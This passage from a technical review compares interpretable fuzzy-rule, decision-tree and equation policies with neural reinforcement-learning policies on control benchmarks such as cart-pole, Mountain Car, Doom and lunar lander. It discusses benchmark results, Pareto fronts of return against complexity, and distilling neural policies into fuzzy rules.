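When data was scarce, the fuzzy policies balanced much worse than NFQ's neural policies because the world model wrongly predicted that the cart could recover after a failure, which the benchmark does not allow. The swarm found controllers that relied on this error, so they scored well in the model but poorly in the benchmark. NFQ never trained inside the model, so its policies couldn't exploit the error. With 100,000 transitions, the model was accurate enough for the fuzzy policies to outperform NFQ's.

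On swing-up, a policy that never got the pole up would score about −158, so NFQ learned almost nothing. The average fuzzy policy fell just short of success, but the run that scored best in the world model reached −32. Hein and colleagues attribute NFQ's failure to the long planning horizon. NFQ has to work its estimates backwards through hundreds of steps, whereas the swarm method scores each controller on complete simulated attempts. This difference lies in the training methods and has little to do with whether a policy consists of rules or weights. The neural policy was also limited to three actions (full force left, full force right or none), while the fuzzy policy could apply any force in between. Hein and colleagues do not claim to beat the best RL algorithms.

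Readable rules can expose faults that tests miss, a benefit that a table of returns does not measure. For example, one of the successful balancing controllers was tested only from starts with the cart within 0.5 of the centre. When the cart is at 2.3, close to the edge of its permitted range at 2.4, one of the controller's two rules pushes it further out and the attempt fails. Anyone who plots the two rules can see this fault and add such states to the tests.

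### Eight methods with the same data

Finding out whether the rules or the swarm accounted for the difference requires using the same swarm to tune a neural policy in the same world model. Hein and colleagues did this in their 2020 cart-pole study. They gave eight methods the same 10,000 recorded transitions.

Two methods, a linear quadratic regulator and a PID controller, came from classical control theory. The regulator multiplies each measurement by a fixed number and adds the results. The PID controller reacts to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Three methods gave unreadable policies: NFQ, a neural policy with weights set by a particle swarm, and a planner that used a swarm to search for a new sequence of actions at every step. The three readable methods were the fuzzy swarm and two versions of genetic programming, one producing fuzzy rules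 and the other short equations.

The scores are penalties (returns with the sign reversed), so lower is better. The learned policies' scores are averages over ten runs, with standard errors. Each classical controller is a single design.

| Method | Penalty in the world model | Penalty in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Linear quadratic regulator | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| PID controller | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Planning with a swarm | 1.254 ± 0.001 | 4.20 ± 0.04 |
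| NFQ, best version selected | 2.71 ± 0.04 | 5.4 ± 0.2 |
| Neural policy tuned by a swarm | 1.833 ± 0.002 | 2.831 ± 0.003 |
| Fuzzy rules tuned by a swarm | 1.819 ± 0.005 | 2.69 ± 0.03 |
| Fuzzy rules from genetic programming | 1.814 ± 0.003 | 2.798 ± 0.006 |
| Equations from genetic programming | 1.88 ± 0.02 | 2.71 ± 0.03 |

All three readable methods did slightly better in the benchmark than the best neural policy. Under the reward function, a policy that kept the pole up for all 100 steps without ever reaching the target would have a penalty of about 3.2. The planner and NFQ had higher average penalties than this, so some of their attempts ended in failure. Without the world model to select a version, NFQ's penalty was 15.5.

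The two swarm-tuned policies are the cleanest comparison in this literature because they differ mainly in the form of the policy. The fuzzy policy's penalty was 0.14 lower. If no attempts failed, this corresponds to reaching the target about eight steps, or 0.2 seconds, sooner. The standard errors are small enough that luck in the swarm's search is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the two policies were almost equal in the world model and differed clearly only in the benchmark. Every method learned from the same batch of data, and another batch would have given a world model with different errors, perhaps less favourable to the fuzzy policy.

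The task itself is also very easy. One of the equations from genetic programming sets the force in proportion to

$$6.98\,\theta+2\,\dot\theta+\rho+0.94\,\dot\rho$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle, $\rho$ is the cart's position, and the dots mark their speeds. Its penalty was 2.73, against 2.72 for a fuzzy controller with two rules. If a weighted sum of four measurements does this well, the benchmark can't show whether rules or networks are better at anything more complicated. The linear quadratic regulator is a weighted sum too. It probably did worse because it minimises a different cost and assumes that the available force is unlimited.

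The ranking also depends on details of the set-up. On the same benchmark, with the same reward and 10,000 transitions, NFQ clearly beat the fuzzy swarm in the 2017 study but clearly lost to it in the 2020 study. The 2020 study trained its world model to sort rewards into three categories instead of predicting a number, which may have helped the swarm. The scores in the two papers are not directly comparable, probably because the tests began from different states.

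The 2020 study also included an experiment on a real cart and pole built from cheap parts, with data from a person steering the cart with a game pad. The reported controller was an equation, so the experiment did not compare fuzzy and neural policies on hardware.

### A neural network in front of the rules

*Reinforcement learning with Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy systems* (2023) compared a neuro-fuzzy network with a deep Q-network (DQN), the best-known neural method that estimates the value of each action. The task was CartPole, a version of pole balancing in which the policy can only push left or right and earns one point per frame, up to 500. Both networks trained for 100,000 iterations with the same settings, and every 10,000 iterations the study averaged their scores over ten test episodes.

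Both networks learned the task. The paper describes four training runs with different random seeds. In two of them the neuro-fuzzy network learned faster or held on to its solution better, and in the other two there was little difference. If the networks were equally good, the neuro-fuzzy network would still come out ahead in both of the runs that showed a difference one time in four, so these results support calling it comparable to the other network but not better.

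The two networks also had a lot in common, so a large difference in performance would have been surprising. The DQN had 17,410 adjustable parameters and the neuro-fuzzy network had 17,407. About 98 per cent of the neuro-fuzzy network's parameters (17,023) were in the two neural layers, with 128 and 127 units, in front of its fuzzy rules.

The remaining parameters include those of 32 fuzzy rules, 16 for each direction. A reader can see which rules fired, how strongly, and how they turn the network's internal signals into an estimated value for pushing left or right, but not how those signals relate to the pole. After training, some of the curves for "left" had moved to the left and some for "right" had moved to the right, and the paper suggests that they reflect the direction the cart and pole are moving. But nothing in training ties a negative signal to leftward motion. Reversing a signal's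 sign and mirroring the curves that use it would leave the policy's behavior unchanged. The paper acknowledges that it's impossible to see which inputs the rules respond to.

The same paper's controller for the asteroid game, Asteroid Smasher, kept its rules readable, with distances and angles to nearby asteroids as inputs. In each round of training the algorithm tried several random changes $h$ to the conclusions $z$ in a new scenario, and moved a little towards the best of them:

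$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\,(s_{\text{best}}-s_{\text{current}})\,h$$

Here $s$ is a score between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The controller won the 2022 Explainable Fuzzy Challenge, which judged explanations as well as play. The paper compares it only with the hand-tuned version it started from and with versions whose conclusions were random. Training brought what the paper calls a "minor but noticeable" improvement over the hand-tuned version. This is useful to anyone who already has a fuzzy controller, but it doesn't show how a neural policy would have played.

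### Rules that read images

An image has thousands of pixels, and a rule with a condition for each pixel would be useless to a reader. Researchers therefore use a neural network to reduce the image to a shorter list of features, then apply the rules to those features.

*Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) trains both kinds of policy to play Doom, a first-person shooting game. Four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, turn each image into 1,600 features. These go either to an ordinary neural network or to a neuro-fuzzy one. Training the neuro-fuzzy network chooses the verbal terms in its rules and adjusts the curves that define them. For each condition in a rule, the network stores a score for every available term, adds random noise to the scores so that it tries alternatives, and uses the term with the highest result.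 Gradient descent then raises the scores of terms that led to better play. If no existing term fits a feature well, the method adds a new term.

The table shows the best result for each kind of network in seven scenarios, with the standard deviation between test episodes.

| Scenario | Fuzzy rules | Neuro-fuzzy network | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a fixed target with a pistol | 192 | 86.6 ± 9.2 | 85.4 ± 9.3 |
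| Hit a fixed target with rockets | 256 | 37.2 ± 41.6 | 58.4 ± 10.0 |
| Hit a moving target with one rocket | 256 | 0.36 ± 0.50 | 0.29 ± 0.48 |
| Hold a line against attackers | 64 | 25.4 ± 5.4 | 27.2 ± 5.6 |
| Defend against attackers on all sides | 128 | 16.6 ± 3.4 | 17.9 ± 2.0 |
| Dodge fireballs | 192 | 521 ± 188 | 481 ± 297 |
| Collect health packs on an acid floor | 256 | 1,992 ± 340 | 2,100 ± 0 |

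The neural network had the higher average in four scenarios and the neuro-fuzzy network in three. The neural network's lead with rockets at a fixed target was the only statistically significant difference. The two may still differ in the other six scenarios, because the tests appear to compare only 25 episodes per side and would miss a difference of half a standard deviation more often than they would find it. The tests also compare episodes played by one trained network of each kind, so they are weak evidence of whether a new training run would give the same result.

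Each network was the best of 720 trials with different settings, which makes both sets of scores look somewhat better than a typical run. The search slightly favored the neural network, because it chose the settings for the game and the learning algorithm to suit that network. The neuro-fuzzy network had to use the same settings, apart from its learning rate.

Training was very short, at 5,000 time steps per trial. The share of random actions started at 100 per cent and was multiplied by 0.9999 at each training step. If there was one training step per time step, about 61 per cent of actions were still random at the end. Both networks hit the moving target in only about a third of their test episodes. The study shows that neuro-fuzzy networks can learn from images about as well as neural ones early in training, but their performance could differ after longer training.

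The rules are nearly useless as explanations because each has up to 1,600 conditions on unnamed features. A network with 256 rules can have about 410,000 conditions. The study presents its rules as transparent, but notes that a person can read their wording only if there are few enough inputs.

Having so many conditions also makes firing strength hard to calculate in a useful way. Suppose two rules each have 1,600 conditions, which hold to degree 0.90 in the first rule and 0.89 in the second. If the firing strength is the product of the degrees, both strengths are practically zero, but the first is about 58 million times the second, so a difference of one percentage point lets the first rule almost entirely determine the output. The study therefore also tried the geometric mean, a kind of average, which gives firing strengths of 0.90 and 0.89. The two rules then count almost equally, and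 with 256 rules the output becomes a blend of nearly all of them. A further correction spreads the strengths out again by measuring each rule against the average of all the rules. But a rule's weight then no longer reflects how well its own conditions hold, which is what made firing strength easy to interpret in a small controller.

Ou, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzy Centered Explainable Network for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make such rules readable by turning them into pictures. They trained policies for four Atari video games with proximal policy optimization (PPO), for 10 million steps per game. A small transformer extracts features from the screen, and each rule fires according to how closely the features match its centre. A second network converts each centre back into an image, so a person can read a rule as "if the screen looks like this picture, move left".

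In the submarine game Seaquest, a version of the fuzzy network with ten rules did about as well as a standard PPO policy, and one with 45 rules scored much higher. The increase in rules was prompted by the ten pictures, most of which showed objects on the left side of the screen, though a designer could also have tried more rules without looking at any pictures. In the comparison across all four games, the fuzzy network beat two explainable neural policies, but plain PPO was not included.

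The pictures do not always predict what a rule will do. In the paper's interpretation, rule 8 for Breakout, a game where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, favors moving left. In one example, the rule has a firing strength of 0.94 and gives "left" a value of 6.91, far above the other actions. In another, its firing strength is 0.93, but it gives "left" only 1.74 and "fire" 3.52, and the policy chooses "fire". This happens because each rule's conclusion is a formula in the features, so the action values change with the screen even when the match with the picture barely changes. Constant conclusions would make the pictures more reliable as explanations, but might lower the score.

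### Fuzzy rules that train a neural policy

Qin and Zhao (2026), in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, use fuzzy rules to evaluate actions rather than choose them. In their actor-critic method, a neural network (the actor) chooses the actions that steer the robot. A TSK system with 600 rules (the critic) estimates how good those actions are, so that the actor can improve.

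The robot learned to navigate four simulated environments in turn, receiving 90 distance readings from a laser scanner. After the fourth environment, Qin and Zhao tested it again on all four, using five random seeds. Its success rates were 100, 94, 90 and 89 per cent. The best of the three neural systems in the same table had success rates of 72, 56, 71 and 79 per cent, having forgotten part of what it had learned earlier. The trained robot also reached all ten targets in two real environments.

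It is unclear how much of this is due to the fuzzy critic, because the full system also copies demonstrations, replays old experience and protects important weights from change. One experiment isolates the critic, but only in the first and easiest environment. The robot imitated demonstrations for 60 episodes, then explored on its own. From then on, its success rate kept rising with the fuzzy critic, but with a neural critic it started to fall after about 40 more episodes and eventually collapsed.

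The explanation is plausible. A neural critic that has seen mostly successful demonstrations may overrate actions it has never seen, and the actor then learns to take them. The fuzzy critic starts with low values everywhere, and new experience changes a rule's conclusion only in proportion to its share of the total firing strength:

$$Q=\sum_k \bar w_k y_k,\qquad \frac{\partial Q}{\partial y_k}=\bar w_k$$

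Here $Q$ is the estimated value, $y_k$ is the conclusion of rule $k$, and $\bar w_k$ is its normalised firing strength. Rules for distant states therefore stay almost unchanged. Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) and soft actor-critic (SAC), two standard algorithms for continuous control, also deal with overrated actions, but they do so by training two neural critics and using the lower estimate. Qin and Zhao's actor-critic baselines build on DDPG, the older algorithm that TD3 was designed to improve, so their results do not show whether a fuzzy critic is better than the simpler method of using two neural critics.

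The critic's rules can't explain why the robot turns at a particular moment, because the critic is used only in training. Qin and Zhao instead base their explanations on two numbers inside the actor, which they label safety and efficiency. In one run, the safety number rose to 0.76 as the robot passed close to obstacles near its target. A few selected moments like this are weak evidence that the labels fit in general.

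### Choosing what to compare with

Many fuzzy-control papers include no neural policy. *GA-optimised fuzzy control for trajectory tracking of a 3-DOF robotic manipulator* (Abushokor, Abdalhadi and Mysorewala, 2026) describes a fuzzy controller tuned by a genetic algorithm for a simulated robot arm with three joints. Under external disturbances, the tuned controller's tracking error was 89 per cent lower than a classical controller's, 91 per cent lower than an ANFIS controller's and 95 per cent lower than a conventional fuzzy controller's. If tuning can make a twentyfold difference in error between two fuzzy controllers, beating a poorly tuned neural network would be very weak evidence that fuzzy control performs better.

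Ishihara and Igarashi (2020), in *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Policy Represented by Fuzzy Rules*, compared their method only with its own earlier version. Their controller keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. It starts with 20 rules that pair every situation with every action, including dangerous advice such as accelerating hard when the car is fast and the gap is short. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a weight for each rule, to suppress bad advice and strengthen good advice. The earlier version often learned policies that made the car's speed oscillate, so the new one mixes each output with the previous one:

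$$y_t=\frac{y_G+2\lambda\,y_{t-1}}{1+2\lambda}$$

Here $y_G$ is the output the rules would give on their own. With the paper's value of $\lambda=0.06$, the final output is 89 per cent new and 11 per cent old, which reduced the oscillation. The comparison is a fair test of the smoothing, and it also shows that individually sensible rules can combine to produce unwanted behaviour. It is unknown whether a neural policy would have driven better.

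Where studies include neural baselines, these are often old or lightly tuned. NFQ was twelve years old when Hein and colleagues first used it, and the CartPole study took most of its settings from earlier work or software defaults. Such comparisons can make fuzzy policies look better than they are. Comparisons can also underrate fuzzy policies, because researchers have put far more work into training methods for neural networks than into methods for fuzzy rules. For instance, Gevaert and colleagues report that direct neuro-fuzzy Q-learning failed, but that may be due to the learning algorithm even if good rules exist.

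The choice of inputs also affects these comparisons. The four measurements in the cart-pole task describe its state completely, and the Asteroid Smasher program works out the nearest threats before any rule fires. In both cases, people have already decided what is relevant. Neural networks are especially useful when nobody has done this, so tests with hand-picked inputs leave out one of their main strengths. However, such tests are close to the real problem for an engineer whose plant already has a few well-understood sensors.

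Some standard benchmarks have more inputs than these small tasks but fewer than raw images. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 17 measurements and six motors. In the swarm method every rule has a condition on every input, so each rule would have 17 conditions and, with six outputs, 40 numbers to tune. Hein and colleagues warn that the method tends to produce unreadable rules when there are many inputs, which is why they also let genetic programming choose the inputs. None of the studies described here compares a fuzzy policy with PPO, SAC or TD3 on a task of this kind. The design of the 2020 cart-pole study would suit such a comparison because one search method tunes both rules and network weights, but the comparison would also need several independent batches of data and well-tuned modern baselines.

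## How performance changes as rules are added

Each extra rule makes a controller longer to read, so a designer wants to know how much return it adds. Some search algorithms show this by producing a series of controllers, from very small to large, each the best found at its size. On simple tasks, the return stops rising after a handful of rules. On simulated walking robots, a decision tree with about a thousand rules still achieves only around half the return of a neural policy.

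### Pareto fronts

A policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and the two don't score identically. In the notation of *PA2D-MORL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with several objectives, policy $\pi_1$ dominates $\pi_2$ if

$$J_i^{\pi_1}\ge J_i^{\pi_2}\ \text{ for every objective } i,\qquad J^{\pi_1}\neq J^{\pi_2}$$

The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. With return and simplicity as the two objectives, nobody can improve a policy on the front in one respect without making it worse in the other. Suppose a search has found four policies:

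| Policy | Rules | Return | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −120 | yes |
| B | 4 | −110 | yes |
| C | 5 | −112 | no, because B has fewer rules and a higher return |
| D | 6 | −96 | yes |

A simpler method is to merge both objectives into one score. *BASIL* (2025), a method for evolving short rule lists, subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for every condition in the rules. If the policies in the table were penalized for each rule instead, D would score highest for any $\lambda$ below 6 and A for any $\lambda$ above 6. B would never score highest, even though it is the best choice for an engineer who wants at most four rules. A front keeps B available, and the engineer can decide after comparing each policy's performance and number of rules.

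### Three rules for Mountain Car

Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2021), in *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies*, computed such a front for Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must reach the top of a hill. In their version, the car can only push left or right and loses one point per time step, up to 200, so a return of −200 means it never reached the top.

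Their algorithm, Fuzzy MoCoCo (for "multiobjective cooperative coevolution"), evolves two populations, one of sets of membership functions and one of rule bases. A controller needs one of each, so the algorithm tests each new candidate with two partners from the other population, the best available and a random one, and scores it by the better result. Both inputs have the same number of terms, between two and five. The peak of each membership function can move only within the middle three-quarters of its own section of the range, which prevents the functions from merging as "low" and "medium" did in the heating example.

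A rule base is a string with one position for every combination of terms, and each position contains "left", "right" or a blank. Two rules can't contradict each other, because each combination has only one position. The algorithm then merges rules that differ in a single condition, using "or". It measures complexity as the number of filled positions, which for the merged rules equals

$$\text{complexity}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{d} l_{ij}$$

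where $l_{ij}$ is the number of terms that rule $i$ allows for input $j$. When selecting parents, the algorithm prefers policies on the Pareto front, and among those it prefers the ones with few similar neighbours, so that the population doesn't crowd into one part of the front.

In 30 runs, the return rose with complexity up to 5 and then stopped rising, although the largest possible rule base had a complexity of 25. The best policy used four terms per input and three rules:

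- If the car is left and its velocity is low, push left.
- If the car is far left, left or far right and its velocity is high, push right.
- If the car is right and its velocity is very high, push right.

"Low" here means moving left at moderate speed, and "high" means moving right at moderate speed. The rules cover 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 combinations and together achieved a return of −96.17. Bishop and colleagues also calculated a near-optimal policy by dividing each measurement into 1,000 intervals, and its return was about −96. They rounded that figure up to a whole number, so the real gap could be zero. They tested no neural policy, but none could have done noticeably better. The −96.17 comes from the best of 30 runs, scored on the same 30 starting positions used in training, and the return might be slightly lower from other positions.

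The policy's complexity is also low because its rules don't cover every state. No rule mentions a "very low" velocity, so when the car moves left at high speed, no rule fires and the controller has no action. This never happened in the tests, because the algorithm gives −200 to any policy that reaches such a state. Starting the car elsewhere might require more rules, which would raise the policy's measured complexity.

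In *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Bishop and Gallagher (2023) evolved complete rule sets for FrozenLake, a grid world. When moves had very uncertain outcomes, these sets outperformed those of XCS, an established rule-learning system. They had fewer rules but required more computation.

### Letting the search choose inputs and rules

The particle swarm method that tuned fuzzy rules for cart and pole requires a designer to fix the number of rules, and every rule has a condition on every input. In *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2018) let the search choose both the number of rules and the inputs each rule uses. Their method, fuzzy genetic programming reinforcement learning, represents a controller as a tree in which the policy contains rules, each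 rule contains conditions, and each condition contains an input, a centre and a width. The algorithm breeds two controllers by swapping branches of the same type, such as a rule for a rule, so rules and inputs appear and disappear during the search. If a rule ends up with two conditions on the same input, the algorithm deletes the duplicate.

Every block adds to the complexity. A rule costs 10 and its conclusion 1, a condition costs 5 including its input and numbers, and the slope of the output costs 1. For a controller with one output, where rule $i$ has $n_i$ conditions, this comes to

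$$C=1+\sum_i (11+5n_i)$$

Unlike Fuzzy MoCoCo, the algorithm chooses parents by return alone. It keeps the best policy found at each level of complexity, which gives a front of 22 to 41 policies per run. A particle swarm then fine-tunes the numbers in each policy.

Hein and colleagues compared this method with the fixed-structure swarm on two tasks, giving both a similar amount of computation. The fixed structure was better on cart-pole swing-up, where all four measurements matter and the designer only had to try two, four, six and eight rules. With two rules (complexity 63), the swarm's median penalty in the learned world model was 47.05, compared with 48.88 for the best genetic policy of that size or smaller. Lower is better, and about 50 counts as success. The genetic search could have produced the same two-rule controllers, but it had far more possibilities to search and never found one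 as good. On the real dynamics, some genetic policies outperformed the swarm's, probably because the swarm had tuned its rules to errors in the model.

The second task, the industrial benchmark, is a simulation meant to be about as difficult as running a gas or wind turbine. The controller adjusts three settings to limit fuel consumption and wear. The effects are noisy and delayed, so it receives six measurements from each of the last 30 time steps, or 180 inputs. For the fixed-structure rules, a separate procedure first had to rank the inputs by how closely they related to good actions. Those rules needed a complexity of at least 129 for a return of −5,700 in the world model. Genetic programming reached −5,635 at a complexity of 94. The return is only 1 per cent better, but by the formula above the controller's six rules contain five conditions in total instead of twelve.

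So the automatic search paid off where nobody knew which inputs mattered, and wasted effort where the designer already knew.

### Equations, trees and programs

Short equations are another readable alternative to neural policies. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, used a similar method to evolve them. On Mountain Car, even the simplest possible equation, which sets the force equal to the car's velocity, gets the car up the hill. The median penalty stops improving at complexity 5, where it is 41.8, compared with 41.0 for a neural policy. If every start took equally long, that would be a difference of about two time steps. Written as an equation, the neural policy would have a complexity of 1,581. Simple policies also work well for balancing a pole. In the eight-method study by Hein and colleagues, a weighted sum of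 four measurements performed nearly as well as two fuzzy rules.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Policies by Evolutionary Computation* (Hein, 2019) reports that equations outperformed a neural policy on the industrial benchmark once their complexity reached 36 in the world model and 16 on the real dynamics. Hein suspects that the particle swarm training the network's thousands of weights got stuck, so a better-trained network might well have outperformed the equations.

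Decision trees allow a comparison with stronger neural policies. Each leaf of a tree gives the action to take when a series of tests has particular results, so a tree with 1,024 leaves is equivalent to 1,024 if-then rules without blending. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, grew trees with up to 1,024 leaves to imitate neural policies on ten tasks. The table shows six of these tasks, with the inputs and actions listed in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025).

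| Task | Inputs | Actions | Tree's return | Neural return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 | 3 choices | −102 | −101 |
| CartPole | 4 | 2 choices | 488 | 500 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 motors | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 4 choices | 233 | 149 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 motors | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 motors | 1,815 | 3,917 |

Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their best method removes the branches that the policy visits least often and keeps a cut only if the return stays above a limit. As they removed more branches, the return on most tasks fell slowly at first and then sharply. The CartPole tree performed as well with six leaves as with eight, so its performance levels off early as leaves are added.

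On the two robots with six motors, however, even the largest trees lost about half the return. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves is probably to blame. A tree also changes its action abruptly at each threshold, which seems a poor fit for legs that need smoothly varying forces. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) argues that trees suit environments made of categories better than physical ones, because each test in a tree compares one measurement with one threshold. Its trees, trained directly by reinforcement learning, were still competitive with unrestricted models on most of its control tasks. A fuzzy controller blends neighbouring rules, so it might need fewer of them than a tree to move a leg smoothly, but none of these studies tried one on the walking robots.

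Short programs seem to perform as well as deep reinforcement learning only on tasks with few actions. *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026) describes an earlier comparison on eight simulated robots, in which evolved programs matched or beat deep reinforcement learning on tasks with up to three actions and did worse on tasks with more. The evidence is limited, since *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) reports only a small number of earlier studies of such programs in continuous control.

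Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They trained about 40,000 policies to imitate neural networks on 16 tasks, using ordinary trees, trees that test weighted sums, purely linear policies and very small networks. No type was best on every task. A small network best combined return and simplicity on the lunar lander, and a tree did on the video game Pong. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. Fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs describing the objects on the screen, but nothing they tried solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs and 18 possible actions.

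They also count HalfCheetah as solved by fairly simple policies, despite the large gap in the table, because their threshold is a return of 3,000. The tree with 5,023 passes it easily while remaining far below the neural policy. For Walker2d, their threshold is 2,000 and Ringer and Tokic's is 1,500, so a tree with 1,815 meets only the second. Whether a gap matters depends on whether the user needs a robot to walk as fast as possible or just to walk.

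### What can change the shape of a front

A Pareto front of performance against complexity depends on how complexity is measured. Under the 2018 fuzzy method's weights, two rules with four conditions each have a total complexity score of 63, while three rules with one condition each total 49. Counting only rules would reverse that ranking. Kohler and colleagues rewrote all their policies as plain step-by-step code and measured both the time to compute one action and the length of the code. Trees were simpler than small networks when measured by time, since a tree uses only one of its branches for each action, but small networks could be simpler when measured by code length.

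Fewer rules can also be harder to read. Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, found a policy with just two rules that solves Mountain Car in 99.8 per cent of episodes. One of its rules tests whether

$$\left|0.96-\frac{0.63}{x^2}+\frac{0.28}{v}-0.22\,xv\right|\le 0.36$$

where $x$ and $v$ are the rescaled position and velocity. Three fuzzy rules in words are easier to follow, and so is "push in the direction you are moving".

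The front also depends on the optimiser. It shows the best policies that the search found, and better ones may exist at every size, as the swing-up results demonstrate. In *Kozax* (2025), two genetic programming tools both reliably learned to swing up a two-link pendulum, but one of them found simpler policies. A weak search can even make performance fall as rules are added. For example, the StarCraft II controller with four million rules did worse than the tree with 150.

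Chance can distort the curve too. In one series of pruned trees for a lunar lander with continuous thrust, Ringer and Tokic measured a return of 164 with 126 leaves, 206 with 32 and 168 with 31. Returns varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 91 to 157, so these differences may partly be luck. A search that keeps the highest score at each size tends to keep lucky scores, so the policies it selects need to be retested before anyone relies on them. For this reason, Kohler and colleagues reran their selected policies for 100 new episodes.

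The size of the gap also depends on which neural policy is used for comparison. On the lunar lander, *ReShap* (2026) reports trees that kept 82 per cent of one network's return and 46 per cent of another's, while Ringer and Tokic's tree earned a return 56 per cent higher than that of the network it copied. A tree outperforming the network it copied is mostly a sign that the network was poorly trained. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and Zilles, 2025) re-examined four papers in which programs coped with unfamiliar situations and neural policies did not. After simple changes to training, such as giving the networks the same few inputs as the programs or rewarding more cautious driving, the neural policies coped just as well.

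## Copying a neural policy into fuzzy rules

An engineer who wants a fuzzy controller can train a neural policy and then fit rules to its behaviour, a method known as distillation. On three small tasks, copies with two to six fuzzy rules did about as well as the networks they imitated. But in other tests, copies that matched their networks about equally well had very different returns.

### From recorded actions to rules

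The neural policy, or teacher, first controls the system while a program records each state and the teacher's action in it. A clustering algorithm then groups similar states, and each group becomes a rule. The group's centre and spread determine the rule's membership functions, and the teacher's actions in the group determine the rule's conclusion. For example, if a group is centred on a pole that leans 8 degrees right and is still, and the teacher usually pushes right with about 9 N there, the rule is "if the pole leans right and is still, push right with 9 N".

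Recordings of a good teacher contain few mistakes, so the copy has little data on how to correct them. If the teacher always keeps the pole within 3 degrees of upright, the data has no examples at 9 degrees. A slightly worse copy may let the pole lean that far, where its rules are guesswork. *ORCAID*, which fits rules to deep networks, therefore also lets the copy control the system and records what the teacher would have done in the states the copy reaches. It then adds the states where their actions differ most to the training data.

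The copy's return matters most if it runs in place of the network, but its fidelity matters more if it only explains a network that stays in control. In that case, the copy gives a wrong explanation whenever it chooses a different action from the network.

### What Q-learning could not find

Gevaert, Peck and Saeys (2022), in *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, tried direct training and distillation on three standard tasks. For direct training, they replaced the neural network in deep Q-learning with a small neuro-fuzzy controller. For distillation, they used a trained deep Q-network with 64 hidden units as the teacher and repeated the process 50 times per task. They ran the distilled controllers on their own and plotted the returns as curves, but did not list the values.

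| Task | Rules | Trained directly | Distilled from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2 | no satisfactory policy | close to the teacher after about 10 episodes |
| Mountain Car | 2 | no satisfactory policy | close to the teacher after about 5 episodes |
| Lunar lander | 4 | no satisfactory policy | equal to the teacher in about half of the cases |
| Lunar lander | 6 | no satisfactory policy | equal to the teacher more consistently |

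Direct training also failed with two or three times as many rules and more than three times as many episodes. Two rules are enough for a good policy on CartPole and Mountain Car, so the failure can't be due to having too few rules.

It may still be due to a lack of rules to express something else. Q-learning has to estimate the future reward of each action in every state, and a controller with two constant conclusions can only blend two numbers per action. Distillation is less demanding. Gevaert and colleagues turn the teacher's estimates $q_i$ into probabilities and train the copy to reproduce those:

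$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}}$$

Adding the same amount to every $q_i$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the copy has to learn only how much better one action is than another. Setting $\tau=0.1$ magnifies small differences. For example, estimates of 50.0 and 49.8 become probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent, instead of 55 and 45 per cent at $\tau=1$.

The fuzzy copy for Mountain Car works without accurate estimates of future rewards because it only has to compare the values of actions. One of its rules gives "push left" a value of 4.61, although every time step in this task subtracts a point, so the true value can't be positive.

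Other results also suggest that Q-learning was the obstacle. Hein and colleagues used particle swarm optimization to find good two-rule controllers for Mountain Car and pole balancing without a teacher, scoring complete attempts instead of estimating values. The neuro-fuzzy network that did learn CartPole by Q-learning had two neural layers in front of its rules.

### Reading the copied rules

Gevaert and colleagues also simplify the rules. Each condition has an importance weight $v$ between 0 and 1, and its degree of truth $\mu$ enters the firing strength as $\mu^{v}$. With a weight of 0.07, a half-true condition counts as 0.95, so it hardly affects the rule. The method deletes conditions with weights below 0.01 and merges membership functions that overlap almost completely, so that rules can share a term.

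In one CartPole copy, nearly all the weight falls on the speed of the pole's tip, and the cart's speed has disappeared from the rules. The Mountain Car copy uses only the car's velocity. Its two rules give these values to the three possible actions:

| Condition | Push left | No push | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving left | 4.61 | 0.47 | −9.53 |
| moving right | −0.42 | −0.50 | 2.62 |

The policy amounts to pushing in the direction of travel. Because the controller blends the values before it compares them, it pushes left whenever the "moving left" rule has more than about 18 per cent of the total weight, so the switch does not come where the two terms fit equally well. A reader needs the rules' numbers as well as their words to find the speed at which the push changes direction.

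The rules for the lunar lander are harder to read. The lander has eight inputs, two of which only indicate whether a leg is touching the ground. These on-off inputs produced degenerate membership functions, and the copies performed best when they ignored both inputs. Gevaert and colleagues identified vertical speed and rotation speed as the most important inputs, but say they could not easily summarise the whole policy.

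### Four rules or sixteen for a lunar lander

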